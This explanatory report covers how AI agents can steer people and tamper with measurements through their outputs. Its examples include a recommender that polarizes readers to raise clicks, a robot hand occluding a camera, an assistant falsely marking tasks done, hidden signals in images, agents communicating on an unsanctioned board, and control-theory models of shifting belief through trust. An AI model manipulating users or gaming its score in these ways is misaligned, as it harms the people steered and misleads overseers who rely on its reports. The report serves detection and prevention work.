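# How AI agents can manipulate people and their surroundings through their outputs, and how to detect and prevent it

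## Agents, outputs and the surroundings they act on

An AI agent is a system that receives observations and chooses outputs in pursuit of a goal or score. Its outputs, which may be text, commands to other software or signals to a motor, are its only means of affecting anything. They can affect the people who read the text, the records that software keeps, and the instruments that measure how well the agent is doing. These changes alter what the agent observes next and what score it gets, which creates a feedback loop. A system built to raise a score can therefore do so by changing people or measurements, even if no designer intended it.

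This report is about how AI agents influence their surroundings. A large neighbouring field studies influence in the opposite direction, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page to hijack an assistant, or words a request so that it gets past a model's safeguards. The failures described here can occur without an attacker, in a system that works exactly as its developers built it.

Much of the early research concerned recommender systems, the software that picks which posts, videos or articles a person sees. By late 2026 the same reasoning applies to many more systems. *Building always-on agents* (Anthropic, 2026) is a guide to agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026), written for software engineers, covers agents whose tasks take days or weeks, including what they keep in memory and which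 outcomes they never see. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI reports that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. An assistant that has tools, a memory and daily conversations with a person has far more opportunity to change that person and then benefit from the change than one that answers a single question and forgets it.

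### An assistant that recommends news

Take an assistant that recommends news articles. It shows a reader one article at a time, and its developer scores it on clicks.

The agent is the program that picks the article. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) defines an agent as an autonomous system that uses sensors and actuators to achieve specific goals. Bengio and colleagues add requirements, including complex tasks, tool use and little or no human oversight, which the news assistant would probably not meet. Holtman's broader definition is more useful here because the problem requires only observations, outputs and a score.

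Everything outside the agent is its environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as outside it. The environment therefore includes even a robot's own motors and sensors, as well as the news reader's phone, the log that records the clicks, and the reader. The agent can still influence much of its environment, but it does not have absolute control over it. Sutton and Barto also place the calculation of the score outside the agent, because the score defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. In a real product, software on a server calculates the score, and whether the agent's outputs can reach that software depends on how well the system is engineered.

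An output channel is any route by which an agent affects something outside itself. The assistant starts with one, the slot on the page where the article appears. If it can also send push notifications, it has two. An actuator is a physical device that turns an output into a change in the world, here the phone's screen. Some outputs pass through several layers of equipment before they have an effect. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent runs a vat of bacteria that produces useful chemicals. The agent only sets a target temperature and a stirring rate, and lower-level controllers operate the heaters and motors.

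The state is the set of facts about the environment, people's beliefs and moods included, that determine what happens next. The observation is the part of the state, possibly distorted, that reaches the agent. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, illustrate the gap with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics. Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, so a recommender that sees only the records cannot tell the two apart, and yet Alice is likelier to click on an article about federal politics. Her interest is part of the state and no part of the observation. (The literature is not consistent here. For Kasirzadeh and Evans the "state" is mainly the system's record of recent responses, with the reader's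 interests as a hidden variable beside it, whereas *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) identifies the state with the user and their history together.)

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its outputs based on its observations. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines it as a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state, so the same observations can lead to different outputs. After three clicks on sport, the assistant's policy might give a football story a 60% chance of appearing next and split the rest among other topics.

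Reward is the number that training pushes a system to make large. Here it is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The horizon is how many future steps count when the developer's software scores an output. With a horizon of one, the choice of an article counts as good only if the reader clicks on that article. With a horizon of thirty, the score is the number of clicks over thirty articles, so an article that nobody clicks can still earn credit for clicks that come later. Instead of a hard cut-off, designers often use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The total that training tries to raise at time t is then

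G(t) = R(t+1) + γ·R(t+2) + γ²·R(t+3) + …

where R(t+1) is the next reward. At γ = 0 only the next click matters. At γ = 0.9, a click ten steps after the next one still counts for about a third of a click. Readers may know the word "horizon" from another measure. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running set of measurements from an independent evaluator, the time horizon is the length of task, in hours of human expert work, that an agent can complete at a given success rate. It measures difficulty, and it does not reveal how far ahead an agent's score looks.

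Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for adjusting a policy towards reward. The policy starts out more or less arbitrary. It produces outputs, some at random, and the training software records the rewards that follow. The software then adjusts the policy so that outputs with better results become more likely in similar situations and those with worse results less likely. This cycle repeats many times. The difficult part is assigning credit, since the third article may have contributed to a click on the twentieth. The procedure takes no account of *how* the reward came about. Sutton and Barto describe reward as a way of communicating "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved", and they warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because it might learn to capture them and lose the game.

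### Two ways to earn more clicks

Clicks have the same weakness as captured pieces. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender whose developers measure how well it predicts clicks. The paper points out that the recommender can improve by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. Changing users is an example of "auto-induced distributional shift", a change in a system's future inputs caused by its own outputs. The news assistant has the same two options. It can learn that Alice likes politics and Bob likes pictures of his friends, or it can turn Bob into somebody who reliably clicks on one kind of article.

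Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation in which the second option could be worthwhile. Their recommender offers a reader 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" reader starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking on either of the other kinds. Articles from the opposing side gradually make readers more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum chance of 0.75. This effect is loosely based on studies of social media users.

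If the assistant serves this reader left-wing articles throughout, it can expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Suppose, for illustration, that ten right-wing articles are enough to push the reader up to the ceiling. Those ten bring in about one click and the remaining twenty bring in fifteen, for a total of 16. With a horizon of one, showing a right-wing article is always worse, since 0.1 is less than 0.4. With a horizon of thirty, starting with right-wing articles yields more clicks as long as the reader reaches the ceiling within sixteen articles.

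The trained recommender found a detour of this kind. During roughly the first quarter of the sequence, it showed readers centrist and left-wing articles, and their responses revealed their political leanings. In the second quarter, it gave left-leaning readers mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. It then went back to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It treated right-leaning readers the same way, with left and right reversed. Centrists, who were not affected by the simulated polarization, got articles that matched their initial preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans found the same three phases when they tested the policy on readers outside the training population.

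The recommender needed no understanding of people to do this. It used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much future reward each action will bring in each situation, and changing the reader increased that reward. Its only information about the reader was how many articles it had offered from each of the three sources and how many of each the reader had clicked, six counts in all. None of these counts represented politics or belief, and the recommender had no aim of harming anyone.

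The simulation has limits. Kasirzadeh and Evans built polarization into the simulated readers, so there was a polarizing strategy for the system to find. That strategy did about as well as a simple rule that picked sources at random for the first ten articles, then always recommended the source with the best record so far. More worryingly, repeated training runs kept arriving at the polarizing policy anyway.

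Evidence from real readers is harder to get and to interpret. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 field experiment on the social media platform X. The experiment randomly assigned active users in the United States to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. For people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an overall index of political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. This seems to be partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activist accounts, which they keep following after it is switched off.

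So a feed can change its readers' political attitudes, and some of the change lasts. The effect is larger than earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram might have suggested, since switching the algorithm off there changed no political attitudes. But it differs from the effect in the simulation. The experiment detected no shift in partisanship or hostility between the parties, and it gives no reason to think that X's algorithm changed people's attitudes *because* the change made their clicks easier to get.

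*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that when a system keeps learning from its users, it becomes difficult to know whether it has learned about them, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that score well. A company's click data will rarely settle the question, because clicks can go up in all three cases.

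### Steering, manipulation and tampering

Steering is any systematic influence of an agent on a state. It can be bad, but much of it is good. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, the drivers brake, the crash never happens, and the system's predictions turn out false. The system has changed its future data, as its makers hoped. Similarly, the news assistant might show someone a clear explanation of a pension reform, and that person might click on more articles about pensions the following month because they now understand what is at stake.

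Manipulation is steering a person by bypassing or weakening their reasoning instead of informing it. For example, training might produce a policy that holds back the most alarming headline until late at night, when a particular reader is tired and clicks on almost anything. Or the policy might keep showing stories about a health scare but never the correction, because corrections get few clicks. Researchers disagree about what counts as manipulation. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, emphasize whether the person is fully aware of the influence.

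Tampering means changing the sensor, record or process that measures success, rather than changing what it is meant to measure. An assistant with write access to the click log could add clicks that no reader made. An assistant that controlled the page layout could put headlines where readers would tap them by accident. In both cases the score rises while the reader's interests and beliefs stay the same. The *International AI Safety Report* defines "tampering" differently in its glossary, as secretly interfering with the development of a system, for example by inserting hidden code, which is something people do to an AI.

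Developers have to distinguish manipulation from tampering because a remedy for one may not fix the other. Locking the click log would stop invented clicks, but it would not help a reader whom the assistant had polarized, because that reader's clicks are real and the log already counts them correctly. Kasirzadeh and Evans make this argument about their own simulation, although they call the behaviour "user tampering". The reward function in the simulation stays as the designer wrote it, so a click is always worth the same. The recommender instead changes how the reader responds to an article, which is part of the environment. In this report, that is steering, and it is manipulation if it works by bypassing the reader's judgement.

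## Listing what an agent's outputs can reach

The news assistant had one output, the slot on the page, and its effects came back as clicks. Many agents now have several outputs, and the effects come back by more routes. Anyone who wants to know what such an agent could steer has to start by listing its outputs. For each output, the list should include what it changes, what reads or reacts to that change, and each further effect until one returns to the agent. An effect can return as an observation, as part of a score, or as training data for a later model.

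If the effect of an agent's output returns as an observation, it can change the agent's next output. If it returns in a score during training, it can change the policy. If it returns as training data, it can change a future model. An effect that never returns may still do damage, but training cannot reward it, so the agent would produce it only by accident.

### An assistant with chat, email and files

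Suppose an AI assistant chats with an office manager, sends email from the manager's account and edits files on a shared drive. Its developer scores it on the manager's ratings and on how many tasks a shared tracker lists as done. The developer also saves the conversations to train the next version.

| What the output reaches | Through chat | Through email | Through file edits | How the effect returns |
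|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient | The manager believes a supplier has agreed to a date | A supplier feels pressed to answer today | A colleague works from a revised budget | Replies, new requests, ratings |
| Third parties | The manager's team acts on advice passed along | The supplier's driver loses a day off | Payroll pays staff by an edited timesheet | Complaints, or nothing at all |
| Stored records | Notes the assistant keeps about the manager | The sent folder | The files and their edit history | The assistant reads them in later sessions |
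| Other agents | A scheduling agent gets a summary of the chat | The supplier's own assistant answers | A coding agent follows a shared document | Their messages and edits |
| The process that scores the work | The rating button, by way of the manager's mood | A grading model that reads sent mail | The "done" column in the tracker | The score |
| Text that later models train on | Saved conversations | Emails, if the developer keeps them | Documents that someone puts online | The next version's habits |

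For example, the assistant might mark "supplier confirmed" as done in the tracker although the supplier has not answered. The manager reads the tracker and does not chase the supplier. The grading software counts the row, and the assistant's score goes up. Tracing the edit shows that it reaches both the manager's beliefs and the assistant's own score, whereas a list of permissions would show only "can edit the tracker", which seems harmless.

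The scoring row is already a practical concern. NIST, the US standards agency, says developers of large language models have run into reward hacking on coding tasks, where a model gets a high score without doing the intended work. Evaluators have a similar problem because they also rely on automatic grading, and tasks can contain loopholes.

*Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes agents whose main target is the first row of the table, the state of a person, such as their health or judgement. When an older adult misses a dose of medication, a software agent can send another reminder and a robot can fetch the pills, but neither action reveals whether the person forgot, is confused, or refused. The paper counts human services among the agent's channels, along with software, wearables and robots. So if an agent can call in a carer, the carer and whatever the carer then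 does belong on the list.

### The gap between the world and the percept

In the tracker example, the manager wanted something to be true in the world, but the score depended on a word in a column. *Environmental goals*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives another example of this gap. Someone wants an agent to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives pictures from a video camera, and a human observer presses a reward button when they see an apricot on the plate.

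Call the state at time t E(t). It is made up of latent variables, which the agent does not observe directly. The first of them, E₁, is 1 if there is an apricot on the plate and 0 if there is not. S(t) is the percept, or observation, here the camera picture. A(t) is the action, and R(t) is the reward channel, the signal from the button. They depend on one another as follows:

E(t+1) = f(E(t), A(t))

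S(t) = g(E(t))

R(t) = h(E(t), A(t))

The goal is E₁, supplying apricots, but training raises the reward, R. As long as R is 1 exactly when E₁ is 1, learning to get the reward is the same as learning to supply apricots. Arbital lists four ways R could be 1 when E₁ is not. The agent could make easily produced fake apricots that fool the observer, gain control of the button, change how a press of the button registers, or take over the reward signal. If the goal is a function of the percept, any way of producing that percept achieves the goal.

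Careful testing under restricted conditions can miss this. In Arbital's toy problem, the designer first limits the agent's actions to a narrow range. Within that range only some of the latent variables can change, R always equals E₁, and the agent earns its reward with real apricots. When the range widens, the other variables start to change too, and some of their values produce reward with less effort and no apricot. The first phase could not have distinguished an agent that pursues apricots from one that pursues button presses. For the office assistant, the range might widen when somebody grants it write access to the tracker.

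Arbital offers this as an untested thought experiment. Its prediction holds only if training continues after the range widens or the agent can plan well enough to find the new route without further training. A simple policy that no longer learns would probably keep supplying apricots. Adding a second signal that indicates interference with the first helps only until the agent's actions can reach the second signal too.

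*MONA* (2025), a paper about training methods that discourage multi-step reward hacking, includes a small example in which an agent on a grid must push a block into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a block going in. But the grid has two blocks, and the agent can push one in front of the camera to obstruct its view. The episode then continues after a block goes in, so the agent can collect the reward again. Each block in the hole adds 1 to the agent's reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so a second block is worth a detour of up to 100 steps.

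### A robot hand in front of a camera

The best-known physical case dates from 2017, and the robot was simulated. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on tasks for which nobody could easily write a score. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A reward model then learned to predict the answers. It gives every moment of a clip a number, r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

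P(1 over 2) = exp(Σr₁) / (exp(Σr₁) + exp(Σr₂))

where Σr₁ and Σr₂ are the totals for the two clips. Reinforcement learning raises the agent's total, new clips go to the contractors, and the cycle repeats.

One task was to grasp an object. As OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports, the robot placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The contractors saw the scene from a single angle, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues point out in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour. (The display in augmented-reality glasses occupies a similar position, between a person and the thing they are judging.)

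The hand's movement changed the picture, which changed the contractors' choices, which changed the reward model and then the policy. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback throughout training stops an agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. That would not have helped here, because the contractors were wrong about the hand, and the reward model could predict their choices well. More choices from the same angle would have repeated their mistake. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

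In newer robotics work, a vision model often scores the robot's attempts in place of the contractors. These models also make mistakes. In *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey still held above a towel, and 2 out of 5 to an attempt that opened a drawer.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how such mistakes affect a robot that trains on them. A robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. In simulation, the starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. Training against Robometer, a model that estimates success from eight video frames, raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training the same policy on the simulator's own record of the middle drawer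 raised the success rate by 13.9 points and barely changed the rate of wrong-drawer failures.

The result carried over to a physical arm, with 120 trials for each kind of policy. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training against Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

Robometer passed the two checks developers usually run on a reward model. Task success rose during training, and Robometer scored a random success from the starting policy above a random failure about 85% of the time. But most of those failures are easy to mark down because very little happens in them. When a success is compared with a wrong-drawer failure, the figure drops to 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

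Luo and colleagues explain the rise with a standard result about training that penalizes a policy for moving far from where it started. The best policy under that penalty gives each outcome x a new probability of

p_new(x) ∝ p_old(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

where r is the score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Take illustrative scores of 0.5 for a success, 0.45 for the wrong drawer and 0.1 for everything else, with β at 0.5 and starting shares of 17%, 14% and 69%. The new shares are about 28%, 21% and 51%. The wrong drawer scores below a success and still gains ground, because it mostly competes with attempts that score far worse.

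Unlike the hand, the arm did not block anyone's view. The score was computed from the frames, so opening any drawer looked like progress, even the wrong one. Luo and colleagues therefore rescored each attempt on images in which software had put back every object that the instruction did not name. Wrong-drawer failures on the physical arm fell to 10.8%.

Extra cameras would help more with the hand than with the drawer. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) combines several views so that a robot's progress can still be checked when something blocks one of them. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) sets a stricter standard for evaluation, requiring a checker with access to ground truth that the robot system cannot observe. A simulator provides this access with almost no extra work, but in a warehouse somebody has to build a way to get it.

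### Cars that plan around drivers

An autonomous car's outputs are steering and acceleration, and the people in other cars react to both. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, made those reactions part of the plan. They first used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, to estimate what human drivers are trying to achieve. The car then chooses its controls u to maximize

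R_car(x, u, d(x, u))

where x is the current state of the road and d(x, u) is the driver's predicted response. The control u appears twice because a movement can pay off directly or through what it makes the driver do. In a poster, Sadigh and colleagues contrast this with a car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle. The older kind of car merges behind the driver. The new one merges ahead and counts on the driver to brake.

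The car also blocked two lanes to get a driver into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the driver would go first. Nobody had programmed these maneuvers. In a longer version of the work, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), the car creeps forward to learn about a driver's attention or driving style from how the driver reacts.

Two publications describe the results differently, though both could be right. The National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) describes the cars as more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that cars planned this way were starting to become more aggressive.

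The 2016 approach assumes that drivers keep responding in the same way, and they do not. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, found that people learned to anticipate such a robot within about a dozen encounters and then ignored it. To keep its influence, the robot had to account for how people adapt. In one experiment a drone and a person repeatedly crossed paths, and the drone gained by making the person wait. Its new objective was roughly

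reward for crossing quickly and safely + λ · H

where H is the person's uncertainty about what the drone is trying to do, and λ is a weight. In other words, the drone scored better by keeping the person guessing. Over 25 crossings with each of 11 participants, it spent significantly less time backing away than a drone using the older method.

A second experiment put 20 people in a driving simulator for 180 short drives each. Drivers slowed down or yielded more for a car using the full method than for one using the older method, and the effect lasted. They also found the car using the full method harder to predict. The participants were mostly young men from around one university, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary traffic. In the intersection task, the car using the full method also had fewer collisions.

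A machine can influence people without any model of how they will respond. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) analyses an experiment in which 50 licensed drivers encountered autonomous cars with three driving styles in virtual reality. The cars that never yielded typically crossed the intersection first, regardless of who had the right of way.

Robots that talk can influence people through channels that a list of software tools would leave out. In an exploratory study, *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), a language model ran a Pepper humanoid robot that tried to persuade people. Participants singled out the robot's gestures and voice as especially effective, and it complimented them whether or not they went along with it. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review, argues that adaptive behaviour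 can become more persuasive when a physical robot performs it. The evidence so far is suggestive. In one study the review covers, for example, people were more willing to keep using a robot than a speaker after the system failed.

### Routes that are easy to miss

Tests tend to end before delayed effects appear. A trial of the older drone or car limited to a few encounters would have shown that it influenced people, but not how they later adapted.

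An agent's outputs take the longest to have an effect when they act through training data. Robots increasingly learn by imitating recorded attempts, and often the robot's own success detector labels the recordings. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures* (2026), where "manipulation" means handling objects, describes how a failed attempt that the detector labels a success enters the training set as a good example, and a later policy imitates it. By then the original attempt may be one of thousands that nobody has looked at.

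Shared files can contain information that readers can't see. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2017 case in which an image model turned aerial photographs into maps and then rebuilt the photographs from the maps. Its training rewarded rebuilt photographs that closely matched the originals. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed plain grey there, but the dots reappeared in the rebuilt photograph because the model had stored them in the map as a signal too faint for people to see. The model had learned to make the maps and rebuild the photographs together, which makes a private code much easier to develop, so the case is weak evidence of how often an office assistant would do this. But a person who checks a shared document by reading it would miss such a signal.

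An agent's outputs can reach other agents. Dharna and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a program adjusted the difficulty of a simulated robot's task for two learners and was rewarded for the gap between their scores. Its designers wanted it to find usefully difficult tasks, but it appeared to tell the learners apart, hindering one and helping the other. The learner it helped also earned more reward as the gap grew. The researchers did not fully establish how the program recognized the learners.

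Messages between agents can affect people too. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites an earlier study which found that watching a humanoid robot persuade another agent had a larger effect on how much people liked a topic than direct persuasion did. Agents also don't always keep to the channels their developers gave them. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

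If one agent can write something that a second agent reads and acts on, everything on the second agent's list also belongs on the first agent's list. The office assistant may have no access to the grading software, but if a maintenance agent does and takes its instructions from a document on the shared drive, the assistant can reach the software by editing that document.

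## Writing the agent and its surroundings as a control problem

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system towards a target, has mathematics for how far each of an agent's outputs can change something and whether the agent can keep it in the changed state. A list of what the outputs can reach leaves out both. Engineers developed the theory for machines such as aircraft and chemical plants, but it also applies, more loosely, to an assistant and the person it talks to.

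### From a thermostat to a café

Suppose a homeowner sets a thermostat to 20°C and the room is at 18°C. The thermostat turns the heater on, then turns it off once the thermometer reads a little over 20. If somebody opens a window, the reading falls and the heater comes back on. The thermostat works without any information about the window because the cold air lowers the reading.

The room's temperature is the state, the on/off signal is the output, and the thermometer reading is the observation. The open window is a disturbance, meaning anything that changes the state and does not come from the agent. The general form is

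next state = f(state, output, disturbance)

observation = h(state)

where f stands for how the surroundings work and h for the sensor. Arbital's apricot equations have almost the same form, but without a disturbance. With people the disturbance matters a great deal, since friends, newspapers and plain experience all act on the beliefs that an agent might be steering.

A system is closed-loop if the agent's outputs affect what it later observes. A heater on a timer is open-loop, because it runs for an hour every morning whether or not the window is open. A billboard is also open-loop. A salesperson who watches the customer's face is part of a closed loop, because they can see how the customer reacts to what they say.

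*AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) adapts the standard diagram of a thermostat, replacing the house with a person and the target temperature with an "influence objective", such as getting that person to buy a certain product. The sensors are the cameras, microphones and eye-trackers in augmented-reality glasses, and the controller is a generative AI system that can change what the wearer sees and hears. Rosenberg's "AI Manipulation Problem" is the risk that arises when such a system influences a person, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats.

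Rosenberg's main example takes place in a coffeehouse. While a customer wearing the glasses looks the other way, the system adds a lifelike couple at the next table. They chat about nothing in particular until the customer's gaze or a slight smile indicates that he is listening. He wants to buy a car, and a carmaker has paid to reach him, so the couple start to praise the one they have just bought. They talk more about performance if his attention rises when they mention the engine, and move on if it drops when they get to the sound system. The system reads these reactions from his face and pupils, and he doesn't know that they are steering the conversation.

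This is a thought experiment, and the loop would work only as well as the glasses could read a person's interest in engines from his pupils. But a chatbot could run the same loop without glasses, because every reply the user types is a reaction. Rosenberg also expects platforms to record which tactics worked on each person, which would add a slower loop that makes later conversations more effective.

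A good tutor goes through the same four steps: she explains, sees a puzzled face, tries another explanation and checks again. The loop therefore identifies systems that can steer a person well, but manipulation depends on something more, such as the hidden sponsor and the fake customers in the coffeehouse. Rosenberg nevertheless proposes banning real-time loops in which an AI optimizes its persuasive effect on a person.

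### A single plan against repeated correction

The difference that feedback makes shows up in a small example. The example is invented, and so are all its numbers. Let x be how strongly a person believes something, on a scale from 0 to 1. Once a day an agent sends a message of strength u, and once a day a friend argues the other way. The next day's belief is

x' = 0.9x + 0.1u − 0.02

The person keeps nine tenths of yesterday's belief, the message contributes a tenth of its own strength, and the friend takes off 0.02.

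The agent's target is x = 0.6. If it ignores the friend, it will calculate that belief settles at the value of the message, and send u = 0.6 every day. Setting x' equal to x gives x = u − 0.2, so belief actually settles at 0.4. The friend's small pull has this much effect because it comes every day and each message closes only a tenth of the gap between belief and message.

An agent that observes the belief can adjust its message strength, u, by adding a tenth of the shortfall after each message. If x = 0.4 and u = 0.6 at the start, the shortfall is 0.2, so the next message has a strength of 0.62. Belief hardly moves at first, passes 0.6 after about two dozen messages, peaks at roughly 0.64, and then settles at 0.6 with u at 0.8.

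The agent's rule contains none of the numbers in the equation. The agent needed only a target, a reading of the belief, and the knowledge that stronger messages raise that belief, so it didn't have to find out that the friend existed.

An agent that knew about the friend's pull of 0.02 could have sent u = 0.8 from the first day without observing anything, and it would also have held belief at 0.6. Feedback helps when something is unknown or changes. If the friend's pull rises to 0.03, the fixed message of 0.8 leaves belief at 0.5, while the agent with feedback raises its message to 0.9 and brings belief back to 0.6. One-shot persuasion, such as a leaflet or a single generated essay, depends on correct assumptions about the person and everyone around them, whereas an agent in a conversation can adjust as it goes.

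Feedback has limits. If no message can be stronger than 1, a friend who pulls by more than 0.04 keeps belief below 0.6 whatever the agent sends. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses an older term from cybernetics, "requisite variety", for having enough capacity to deal with the disturbances that get in the way of a goal. The same arithmetic suggests that messages of equal strength steer an isolated person more easily than one with argumentative friends.

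Researchers work with equations much like this one. Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, model a user's opinion as

x' = αx₀ + βx + (1 − α − β)u

where u is a recommendation and x₀ is the user's original opinion, which keeps pulling them back much as the friend did. One of their simulations uses α = 0.1 and β = 0.7. With those values, a recommendation that never changed would bring the user to rest two thirds of the way from their original opinion to the recommendation.

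Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, take the opinions of a whole network as the state and look for the best recommendations to send. For one user and one topic, with opinions on either side of zero, their system minimizes the total over time of

−e·x·u + p·x² + q·(x − x_eq)² + c·u²

The weight e rewards engagement, which is high when the recommendation agrees with the user's opinion. The weight p penalizes extreme opinions, q penalizes moving the user's opinion away from x_eq, where it would settle without the recommender, and c penalizes strong recommendations.

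For a given opinion x, the recommendation that makes this expression smallest is u = e·x/(2c), and it lowers the cost by e²x²/(4c). That saving grows with the square of the opinion, and so do the penalties. The problem is well behaved if

p + q > e²/(4c)

With p + q = 1 and c = 1, the engagement weight has to stay below 2. Above that, a more extreme user can score better on the objective. Mariano and Frasca prove that opinions in the model can then grow without limit, or that there may be no best recommendation. Real opinions do not grow without limit, so the result is a warning about the objective rather than a prediction about users. A designer could use it to detect bad weights by calculation, before anyone uses the product.

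### Changing a belief by way of trust

Suppose a developer stops the agent from arguing for the belief at all. The agent can still be pleasant. It can remember a birthday, agree about the weather, or do small favours, and all of that raises trust. In a second invented example, the state has two parts:

trust' = 0.9·trust + u

belief' = 0.2·trust + 0.8·belief

The output u appears only in the line for trust. Trust falls by a tenth each step unless the agent adds to it. Belief falls by a fifth each step and gains a fifth of the current trust, because the person gives more weight to what they take to be the agent's view.

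In matrix form this is s' = As + Bu, with

A = [[0.9, 0], [0.2, 0.8]] and B = [1, 0]

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Properties of LTI State-Space Models* sets out the same form for systems with any number of states. Controllability is the extent to which a sequence of outputs can bring the state to any chosen value, and for linear systems there is a short test for it. (Some textbooks call this property reachability, and reserve "controllability" for bringing the state to zero.)

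B holds the effect of one unit of output a step later, which is one unit of trust and no belief. AB holds the effect a step after that, which is 0.9 of trust and 0.2 of belief. Put the two side by side as columns:

[B, AB] = [[1, 0.9], [0, 0.2]]

The determinant is 1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0 = 0.2. Because it is not zero, the two effects point in different directions, and the agent can combine them to reach any pair of trust and belief values. To move from zero to a trust of 0.5 and a belief of 0.6, it sends u = 3 and then u = −2.2. Trust rises to 3 after the first step and falls to 0.5 after the second, while belief stays at 0 and then rises to 0.6.

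No real person would go through that, and the test does not check whether outputs are plausibly sized. A gentler plan is to send u = 0.06 at every step. Trust then rises slowly towards 0.6 and belief follows, reaching about 0.55 after thirty steps. The test also checks only whether the agent can reach a state, not whether it can stay there, which is harder. In this example, belief stays constant only when it equals trust, so to keep belief at 0.6 the agent must also keep trust at 0.6.

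Changing the 0.2 to 0 cuts the link. AB becomes [0.9, 0], the determinant is zero, and belief shrinks by a fifth at every step no matter what the agent does.

So the developer has to find the indirect links as well as block the direct route. For instance, a rule that an assistant must not discuss elections leaves open the route through trust, and the assistant's remark six weeks later about which newspapers are reliable might not look like a discussion of elections. Weakening a link can be nearly as useful as cutting it. If the 0.2 were 0.01, the system would still pass the test, but holding belief at 0.6 would take a trust of 12.

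### What the agent can see

In both examples, the designers could assume that the agent was able to measure a person's beliefs. Real agents mostly observe clicks, ratings and typed words. When observations don't fully determine the state, the agent has only partial observability, as with Alice and Bob's identical clicks.

An agent can steer something it cannot observe, as the trust example shows. Suppose the agent observes trust but never belief. Belief has no effect on trust in these equations, so the trust readings contain no information about belief. The agent can still send 0.06 at every step, and belief still moves toward 0.6.

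Hiding a variable can also fail to hide it. Let the agent observe belief and never trust. From two readings in a row it can work out

trust = (belief' − 0.8·belief) / 0.2

If belief rises from 0.30 to 0.36, trust must have been 0.6. Similarly, a company that promises not to measure its users' emotions could still infer them if they affect something else it records in a regular way.

In Lanzetti and colleagues' model, the recommender shifts users' opinions without observing them. It receives a reward, roughly equivalent to a click, that is larger when its recommendation is closer to the user's opinion. It repeats whichever recommendation has earned the most reward so far and tries a random new one at fixed intervals.

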